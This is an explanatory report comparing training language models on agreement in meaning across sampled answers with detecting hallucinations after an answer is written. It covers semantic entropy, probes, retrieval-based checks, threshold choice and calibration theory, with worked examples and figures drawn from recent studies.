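# Training language models on semantic equivalence signals versus detecting hallucinations after the fact

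## What is being compared, and how is agreement in meaning measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, which means they write fluent answers that are false or that no evidence supports. Many hallucinations are unstable, so the model gives a different answer when a user asks the same question again. Developers can use this instability in two ways. They can sample several answers during training, measure whether the answers agree in meaning, and use the result to change the model. Or they can leave the model unchanged and measure the agreement when someone asks a question, to check the answer.

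*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Given the same instructions each time, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutant and the wrong answer. Someone who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer they get is the right one. A post-hoc detector (a separate procedure that scores an answer's risk of being false) would ask the question perhaps ten times, find that the answers disagree, and attach a warning or withhold the answer. This would not change the model, which would still write "G12D" as often as before. Training would change how often it does so, ideally to never, but a training signal that rewarded only agreement could also teach the model to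 write "G12D" every time.

### Errors that resampling can expose

Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, describes the practical test in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which is to ask the question again with a new seed and see whether the answer changes.

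Many false answers pass that test. A model will repeat an error if it learned a common misconception from its training data, if its reasoning has a systematic flaw, or if training rewarded it for misleading. A wrong answer that has the same meaning in every sample is called a self-consistent error, and no measure of disagreement can detect it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a disagreement score computed from five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The score was only slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones (0.115 against 0.060 on average), and it ranked them little better than chance.

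Surveys often divide hallucinations differently, by what the output conflicts with. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination conflicts with a text that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness hallucination in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary states that the regulator rejected it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same two categories. Either kind may or may not be a confabulation, because a model that summarized the article ten times could make the same error every time or only once.

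"Confabulation" has no settled meaning, and one recent definition is nearly the opposite of the one used here. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls an error a confabulation when the model answers wrongly, without admitting doubt, under every paraphrase, instruction and sampling setting tested. If any variation produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The Sotorasib case, where the model sometimes gives the right answer, is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues (2024) and a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues. A model that gives five different wrong answers and never the right one confabulates in both senses. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the two definitions don't come from rival schools. From here on, this report uses the 2024 meaning.

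### From sampled answers to groups of meanings

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is: near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it draws according to its own probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens. They drew one more at 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer and graded for correctness.

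Estimating a model's uncertainty from such samples requires assuming that how often the model produces a meaning equals how strongly it "believes" that meaning. Most work leaves this assumption tacit, so Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state it explicitly in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* and call it sampling faithfulness. It isn't guaranteed to hold, since raising the temperature makes the answers more varied without changing what the model has learned. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) therefore warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that too much randomness inflates the measured uncertainty and too little can hide real inconsistency.

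The natural measure of spread is entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. Entropy over strings of words is misleading because it treats two phrasings of the same answer as different outcomes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives the same answer nine times in ten. Combining the probabilities of the two Paris strings lowers the entropy to 0.33.

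The usual test for whether two answers mean the same thing, from Kuhn and colleagues, is entailment in both directions: A must imply B and B must imply A. One direction is not enough, since "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse. The comparison must also include the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own but implies a full sentence as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues ran the test with DeBERTa, a small language model that its developers had fine-tuned to classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its results matched their own hand labels for 300 generated answers 92.7% of the time on one trivia dataset and 95.5% on a reading-comprehension dataset.

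The alternative is to let a general-purpose model judge. Farquhar and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 whether one answer entails the other, once in each direction. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead ask a judge model whether two answers convey the same meaning, yes or no, and tell it to ignore its own knowledge of the subject.

Both kinds of test sometimes separate answers that belong together and sometimes merge answers that differ. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The clustering step separated these answers and so marked a sound answer as a likely confabulation. OATML report another case in which the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", even though the question was which of them encephalitis inflames. How fine the distinctions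 should be depends on what the person asking needs to know, and no general-purpose test has that information. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups medical answers by clinical meaning, calls the task "inherently underdetermined".

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the equivalence test is the weakest part of the procedure. They built pairs of correct answers that differ a lot in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1. Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors, made the opposite error, giving a score of 0.91 to pairs that contradict each other on the one fact that matters. The test pairs were designed to be hard, which probably explains why these results are so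 far from Kuhn and colleagues' accuracy above 90%. On more ordinary material, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that groupings based on two-way entailment agreed with a human annotator on 80% to 89% of answer pairs.

Better tests of whether answers agree in meaning help detect hallucinations. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on sampled answers to treat two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct answer and an incorrect one as different. Using this encoder in existing detectors improved them in 120 of 126 settings.

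There is also reason to think the mistakes cluster where they do the most harm. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyzes how the estimate changes when a judge's chance of wrongly declaring two answers equivalent depends on the pair, for instance when it is higher for close meanings than for distant ones. G12C and G12D, which differ by one letter, may be one such close pair.

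### Why the grouping can depend on the order of the answers

If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then in principle A means the same as C. The standard clustering procedure relies on this transitivity to make fewer comparisons. It takes the sampled answers one at a time and compares each with a single member of every existing cluster, usually the first. If the test finds a match, the answer joins that cluster; otherwise it starts a new one. This is called greedy clustering because it never revisits a decision.

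However, a judge compares answers one pair at a time, and Yu and colleagues point out that its verdicts need not be consistent with each other. A lenient judge might accept "1998" as equivalent to "October 1998", and "October 1998" as equivalent to "1 October 1998", but reject the pair "1998" and "1 October 1998". If "1998" comes first, "October 1998" joins it, while "1 October 1998" is compared only with "1998" and forms a second cluster, giving an entropy of 0.64. If "October 1998" comes first, both of the others join it in a single cluster, and the entropy is zero. The entropy therefore depends on the order of the answers, even when the answers and verdicts are the same.

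Researchers have measured such inconsistencies in a related task, judging the quality of texts. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines the pattern in which a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers one of A and C. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judge models violated transitivity at overall rates of about 1% to 4%, but between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one violation. These figures are only suggestive here because they concern judgments of quality, not meaning.

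Other clustering rules don't depend on order but have their own drawbacks. *VISTA* (2026) tests every pair and puts any chain of linked answers into one cluster. This would merge all three dates in any order, but it would also merge two quite different answers if enough intermediate ones connected them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a model to number all the answers by meaning at once, which always yields a consistent partition, though not necessarily a correct one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey, describes all methods of this family as assuming that equivalence is yes-or-no, symmetric and transitive.

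### Semantic entropy, worked through

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the sampled answers after this grouping:

$$SE = -\sum_{m} p_m \log p_m$$

The sum runs over the clusters of meaning, and $p_m$ is the probability of cluster $m$. With access to the model's token probabilities, one can estimate $p_m$ by adding up the probabilities of the answers in that cluster. Otherwise, one can use the share of samples that fall in the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues call this second version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well.

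Suppose ten answers to the Sotorasib question fall into clusters of six ("G12C"), three ("G12D") and one (some other protein). The cluster of six contributes $-0.6 \log 0.6 \approx 0.31$ to the entropy, the cluster of three $-0.3 \log 0.3 \approx 0.36$, and the single answer $-0.1 \log 0.1 \approx 0.23$. The total is 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Yu and colleagues convert this entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 by taking $\exp(-SE)$, here 0.41. This can be read as the answers being as spread out as if the model were choosing evenly among $1/0.41$, or about two and a half, meanings.

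The score applies to the question, not to any one answer, and at 0.41 it is lower than the largest cluster's share of 0.6. With ten samples it cannot go below 0.10, its value when all ten answers differ, even on a question that the model always gets wrong. The score also does not depend on which cluster is correct. Six answers of "G12D" and three of "G12C" would also give an entropy of 0.90, while ten of "G12D" would give an entropy of zero and a confidence of 1.

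Ten samples also tend to miss some of the meanings the model could produce, so the discrete estimate is too low on average. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing it with estimates from 100 samples. To correct it, they adapted a method from ecologists, who estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen exactly once. In the example, one of the three meanings appears only once in ten samples, which implies that the samples cover about 90% of the model's output and that the true number of meanings is nearer 3.3. Their full correction, which combines this estimate with a second one, brought the entropy closer to the 100-sample value in all twenty combinations of model and dataset they tried.

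### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that of all the questions scored 0.8, the model gets 80% right. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the questions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

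$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when the ranking is perfect.

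Take ten questions, of which a model answers six correctly, and two ways of scoring them:

| Score | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which answer to check, and Matta and colleagues use this point to criticize the field's habit of reporting calibration above everything else. The inflated score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet it assigns 93% confidence to every wrong one. All ten of its values fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.96 and accuracy is 0.60. The inflated score is much easier to repair. With some graded examples, a developer can map 0.98 and 0.93 to sensible values without changing the ranking, whereas no rescaling can produce a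 ranking from a constant score because every answer has the same value.

Calibration also depends on the questions asked. The constant score's ECE rises from 0 to 0.40 on a harder set where the model gets two in ten right.

In practice, a confidence score can do poorly on both AUROC and calibration error. Matta and colleagues asked a model 1,500 short factual questions and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. The stated probabilities were close to certainty almost regardless of the answer, and their AUROC was 0.559. Scoring each answer by the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with it gave an AUROC of 0.825 and about a third of the calibration error of the stated probabilities.

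### Where the signal goes, and what counts as success

A system can use agreement in meaning at inference, in training, or in both. Farquhar and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments established semantic entropy as a detector, use it only at inference and leave the model unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses it in training, to teach the model to decline to answer on its own. Yu and colleagues use it in both. During reinforcement learning, their model samples a group of answers, or rollouts, for each question. In addition to the ordinary reward for being right, a correct rollout gets more reward if it agrees with the others in its group, and an incorrect one gets more if it disagrees. At inference they sample again and compute semantic entropy, expecting agreement to be a better indicator of truth than it was before training.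 This design is unusual among the ten training methods that Yu and colleagues compare, because the other nine all require the trained model to output something besides the answer, such as a stated probability or a verbal hedge.

Claims that a method "reduces hallucination" can refer to quite different results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Training might bring it to 70 right and 30 wrong. A detector might put a warning on 35 of the 40 wrong answers without correcting any of them. Or the model might decline 50 questions, 30 that it would have got wrong and 20 that it would have got right. That leaves 10 false answers and raises accuracy on the questions it does answer from 60% to 80%, but the user gets 40 right answers instead of 60. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer, and scoring rules that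 account for abstention have to express that comparison as a number.

Experiments can easily mix up these results. Kim and colleagues sorted wrongly answered questions by how two models behaved across many rewordings and settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 2% of these questions fell into a group where the models never answered correctly but admitted doubt at least once. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain raised that share to 32%, although the models had been taught no new facts. The share on which the models were wrong every time and never admitted doubt fell from 36% to 4%. The same study found that seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average risk scores to questions in the admitted-doubt group, so part of a detector's apparent success can come from flagging answers that already express doubt.

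## How do detectors catch a confabulation after the answer is written?

A confabulated answer usually reads like a correct one, so a detector needs evidence beyond the wording. It can sample more answers from the model, examine the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, or check the answer against outside sources. Each method usually produces a risk score, and someone still has to decide how high the score must be before the system acts.

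### Sampling more answers

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and tested it on OPT, a family of open language models. The largest they tested had 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models answered about 8,000 trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) and about 8,000 questions on passages they could read (CoQA). An answer counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. When the largest model got a trivia question right, its ten samples contained 1.9 different meanings on average, against 3.9 when it got the question wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia and 0.77 on the passages. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on trivia the count alone did nearly as well.

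In a later blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that software bugs had made these early 2023 results much worse than they should have been. They also changed the formula. The 2023 version averaged $-\log p$ over the clusters, which gave a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For the Sotorasib clusters of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that average is 1.34. The 2024 version weights each cluster by its probability, which gives the 0.90 calculated earlier.

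The 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues covered six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which held trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google queries and school arithmetic problems. Some datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because models that had them made too few mistakes to study. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

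Three other methods had AUROCs about 0.1 lower. Entropy over strings of words, without grouping by meaning, scored 0.691. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true, scored 0.698. The third method, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer was right, scored 0.687. It did worse still when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

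The test counted every wrong answer as a target, including errors that a model repeats each time, which sampling cannot reveal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. A user who wants to avoid false answers of any kind can take 0.790 as the method's actual score.

The discrete version of semantic entropy needs only the sampled answers, so the researchers could also use it on GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time.

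SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, uses a variation of the same idea. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as sampling several outputs and looking for sentences that the samples disagree with or contradict. It therefore scores the text that the user received, whereas semantic entropy scores the question. Suppose again that ten samples split into six "G12C", three "G12D" and one other protein. Seven of the ten samples conflict with the answer if the user received "G12D", and four conflict if the user received "G12C", but semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases.

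### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole text is of little use. Having the model rewrite each sentence several times and comparing the versions doesn't work well either. Farquhar and colleagues found that one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession, which shows only that the model could have presented its facts in a different order.

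Their solution turns each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer. For "She was born in Leeds", one might be "Where was she born?"
3. The original model answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. The detector computes semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averages over the six questions.

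The researchers tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They checked 150 claims by hand and found 45 of them false. The method ranked false claims above true ones better than both P(True) and simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, P(True) did slightly better on the claims that remained after the riskiest fifth were discarded. Most of the method's errors came from the second step, because the generated questions sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim. The test was small, and the procedure needs 18 extra answers for every claim.

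### Predicting entropy from a single answer

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state and updates it at each layer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single hidden state could predict whether the model's answers would vary. If so, a detector would not need to sample any answers when a user asks a question.

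To build the probe, they had the model answer each training question once and recorded its hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy of those answers, and chose a cut-off that split the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. They fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of high entropy. The sampling is needed only to build the probe.

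The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, the dataset and the layer. They did only slightly worse when they used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had started its answer. One experiment suggests that the probes respond to actual uncertainty. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% while its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without such passages. Some of the highest scores may instead reflect the type of question. The biomedical dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings, so a probe could do well there just by recognizing them.

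### Probes for entropy and probes for falsehood

A developer can also train a probe to predict whether the answer is wrong. The probe may still be a logistic regression on the same hidden states, but its training labels come from an answer key instead of sampling.

The choice of label matters most when a model repeats an error. If a model incorrectly answers "G12D" ten times out of ten, the entropy label for that question is "low", and a probe trained on such labels learns to treat the answer as safe. A probe trained to detect falsehood could learn to recognize such cases, because its labels come from an answer key that marks the answer as wrong. However, someone must supply the correct answers for those labels, whereas entropy labels need only questions.

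Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. On many trivia questions, the model's ten samples all agreed, giving an entropy of zero, though some of the answers were wrong. A probe trained on correctness still gave these questions different risk scores, often higher ones for the wrong answers. On the whole test, the probe's AUROC was 0.89, against 0.84 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, though, semantic entropy did better, with 0.88 against 0.81.

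Falsehood probes seem to generalize less well to new questions than entropy probes do. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, the two kinds of probe did about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that a falsehood probe may pick up clues specific to its training data, such as which subjects the model tends to get wrong. Neither kind of probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers.

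### Marking false names and dates as the model writes them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained falsehood probes to score every token of a long answer. They focused on entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations) because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

The researchers first collected long answers to prompts about science, law, famous people and other topics. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify. They counted the last two labels as hallucinated and gave each token the label of its entity.

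The probe is again a logistic regression. It computes the probability that token $i$ belongs to a hallucinated entity from that token's hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$, at a layer near the end of the network:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the weights that training sets, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Long entities cause a problem, because the error may sit in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and it would be a mistake to penalize the probe for giving "born" a low score. The training loss therefore has two parts:

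$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label $y$, which is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. The first sum compares every token's score with its label and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight $w_i$ of other tokens. The second sum uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity $s$. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the goal shifts from matching the crude token labels to producing at least one high score in each false entity.

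On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The comparison is less favourable to the probe than it looks, because Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy for each entity by cutting the text just before it and having the model continue ten times. Farquhar and colleagues had rejected similar resampling because continuations can differ for reasons unrelated to the fact in question. Obeso and colleagues did not test the slower procedure of claims and questions.

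A second version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90. It adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained inside the model, so it can change what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without any restraint lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 71% to 63%. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's output, accuracy stayed at 71% and the AUROC barely fell. Some adapters trained with little restraint also made the model express doubt more often, although the evidence for this is a handful of examples.

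The entity approach works better for errors in a single name or number than for sentences that connect real people and events in the wrong way, because no single entity in those sentences is false.

### Checking against outside sources

Sampling and probing both depend on the model that wrote the answer, while a retrieval-based check looks for outside evidence. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts a central bank's interest rate at 4.25%. The system looks up the current rate, finds 5.00% and flags the answer. It would flag the answer even if the model had said 4.25% in every sample, and it can also supply the correct figure.

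For long texts, such systems usually extract each claim, search for evidence and have a language model compare the two. Obeso and colleagues used a similar procedure for labelling and measured its accuracy. They had a language model insert 904 false details, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, into 100 passages based on Wikipedia articles. Claude with web search found 729 of them, or 81%. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the entities it checked in the unaltered text. In a separate check on 50 entities from real model answers, a person searching the web agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time. Obeso and colleagues expect the Wikipedia figures to overstate accuracy somewhat, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to find.

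These error rates also limit what the probes can achieve, because the probes learned from the same labels. The checking model can itself hallucinate. In rare cases, Claude reported an error in a sentence that the text did not contain, such as one about an investment in Facebook. The researchers could remove these reports automatically by requiring every flagged phrase to appear word for word in the original.

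Having a language model judge the answer without searching uses fewer resources, but *HalluScan* (2026) points out that the judge can itself hallucinate. A model can judge its own short answers tolerably well. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether their own answers contained a hallucination and got AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long texts. Training the models specifically for this task helped very little.

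Kossen and colleagues note that retrieval may help less with reasoning, where the mistake can be in a step that no web page discusses.

### How the detectors rank in recent tests

Semantic entropy was the best detector in the 2024 experiments. In tests from 2025 and 2026, it was still strong on short factual questions, but well-trained falsehood probes beat it in some settings, most clearly on long texts. The table gives AUROCs from two of these tests. The figures from Phillips and colleagues are averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Obeso and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, and the table shows their results for the plain probe without adapters.

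| Test | Material | Semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Falsehood probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Trivia | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Biomedical questions | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Medical exam questions | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Trivia | 0.81 | not tested | 0.95 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long factual answers | 0.71 | not tested | 0.87 |
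| Obeso and colleagues | Long medical answers | 0.60 | not tested | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.79 | not tested | 0.86 |

The two studies disagree about trivia, probably largely because their set-ups differed. Phillips and colleagues trained each probe on 700 questions and used the hidden state from before the model began to answer. Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 labelled answers and scored the tokens of the answer. They also kept only trivia questions on which five sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, so they would usually have excluded a question like the one about Sotorasib, which the model sometimes gets right. Model size may matter too. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the plain probe and semantic entropy performed almost equally well on trivia and on mathematics.

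The two signals make partly different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. Phillips and colleagues report that combining generally helps, but their detailed results for semantic entropy are mixed. Adding the falsehood probe raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 on trivia, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 on the biomedical questions and from 0.70 to 0.69 on the medical ones. With only 150 test questions per dataset, changes this small may be noise. The gain was clearer for the two probes that need no extra sampling, which together reached 0.82 on trivia, almost as high as semantic entropy.

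Semantic entropy is no longer the obvious choice, even among sampling methods. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compared detectors by the share of problem questions they caught when set to raise a false alarm on 10% of the others. Across four models, semantic entropy caught 76% to 87% on TriviaQA and 51% to 57% on CoQA. A method that scores how similar the answers are, instead of sorting them into clusters, caught 85% to 89% on TriviaQA and 61% to 68% on CoQA. These numbers make all sampling methods look better than they are, because a question counted as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers were right. The label therefore partly measured whether the model's answers varied.

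Detectors can also do far worse. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT had 0.58. The paper's own detector, which combines 31 features including semantic entropy, reached 0.82 in its best run. Researchers who propose a new detector benefit when its rivals score poorly, but *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 existing detectors, also found that performance depends heavily on the task and the model. Phillips and colleagues add that larger frontier models may fail in different ways from the small ones they tested.

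### Acting on a flag

Once a score passes the threshold, the simplest option is to show the answer with a warning and let the user check it. The system can also withhold the answer. An entropy probe allows this before the model has written anything, and a probe that scores each token can stop the model mid-sentence.

Another option is to use a detector that needs little compute to decide which answers get a more demanding check. Pesaranghader and Li suggest running a search when a model's confidence is low, before the customer sees the answer. When software extracts figures from financial documents, an employee would check the values for which the model's confidence is low.

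Generating a new answer helps only if the model often gets the question right. For the Sotorasib question, the largest cluster holds the correct answer, so a system could return that. In another case from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave four different functions for the protein STARD10 and none matched the reference answer, so a fifth attempt would most likely be another guess.

All of these responses depend on the threshold. Take an invented example in which a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and a detector computes the semantic entropy of each:

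| Flag if entropy is above | Wrong answers caught (of 40) | Right answers flagged (of 60) | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 14 | 3 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 24 | 10 | 76% |
| 0 | 32 | 25 | 81% |

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. The last 8 wrong answers have an entropy of zero, so the system could flag them only by flagging everything. If the user needs 90% accuracy, this detector cannot provide it at any threshold. Phillips and colleagues found a real case with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where detectors based on entropy alone could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question.

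To choose a threshold, Phillips and colleagues grade answers to a set of held-out questions and take the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among the answered questions within a target. In the example above, a target of 25% would give a threshold of 0.7. The error rate on new questions can still differ from the target. For targets between 5% and 30%, the difference with semantic entropy averaged 8 percentage points on trivia and 11 on the biomedical questions.

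The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how often the model is wrong. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' better probe caught 72% of false entities at a threshold that flagged 10% of true ones. In a text with 100 entities, 20 of them false, it would raise about 14 correct warnings and 8 false alarms. If a better model got only 5 wrong, the same rates would give about 4 correct warnings and 9 or 10 false alarms, so most warnings would be mistaken.

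Obeso and colleagues also tested withholding answers on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted 76% of them and got 28% of those right. When the system stopped any answer containing a token with a score above 0.5, the model attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider this impractical because it loses about half the correct answers.

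## When does agreement between a model's answers signal that they are true?

Training on agreement and checking for disagreement both assume that an answer is more likely to be true if the model keeps giving it. Sampling doesn't guarantee this, because a model could repeat false answers as consistently as true ones. The assumption holds well for models that have only learned to predict text. It is less reliable for chat models, and it fails completely for some errors.

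### How learning to predict text can make agreement informative

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. The first stage does not reward the model for giving consistent answers or for knowing how often they are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this stage still produces a useful form of confidence as a by-product.

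Their measure groups sampled answers by meaning and defines the semantic confidence on a question as the share of answers in the largest group (0.6 in the Sotorasib example). A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that when the largest group holds 70% of the answers, it is right 70% of the time.

Suppose a model's main answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. The model could improve its predictions on these questions by scaling down the probability of every phrasing of its main answer until they total 60%, and scaling up everything else to total 40%. Training penalizes a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next (the cross-entropy loss). When the main answer is right, the adjustment raises the loss by $\log(0.7/0.6) \approx 0.154$.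 When it is wrong, the loss falls by $\log(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.288$. Since the main answer is right 60% of the time, the average loss falls by about 0.023. If training has already made every improvement this simple, the model's semantic confidence must match its accuracy.

In general, the adjustment replaces the probability $p(z \mid x)$ of writing answer $z$ to question $x$ with

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the largest group} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

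Here $c$ is the semantic confidence on that question, and $\tau$ is any rule that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is about −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such rule lowers its average loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. The proof works for any way of grouping answers, and a version of it covers models that are only close to calibrated. To argue that real models reach this state, they assume that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. This assumption is plausible, and earlier mathematical work supports a weaker form of it, but it remains a conjecture.

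The argument also requires the adjustment to be easy to learn, which is less obvious because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers rarer, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before the wording is determined, so it needs an internal estimate of which meaning its answer will express. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment. This shows that the network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

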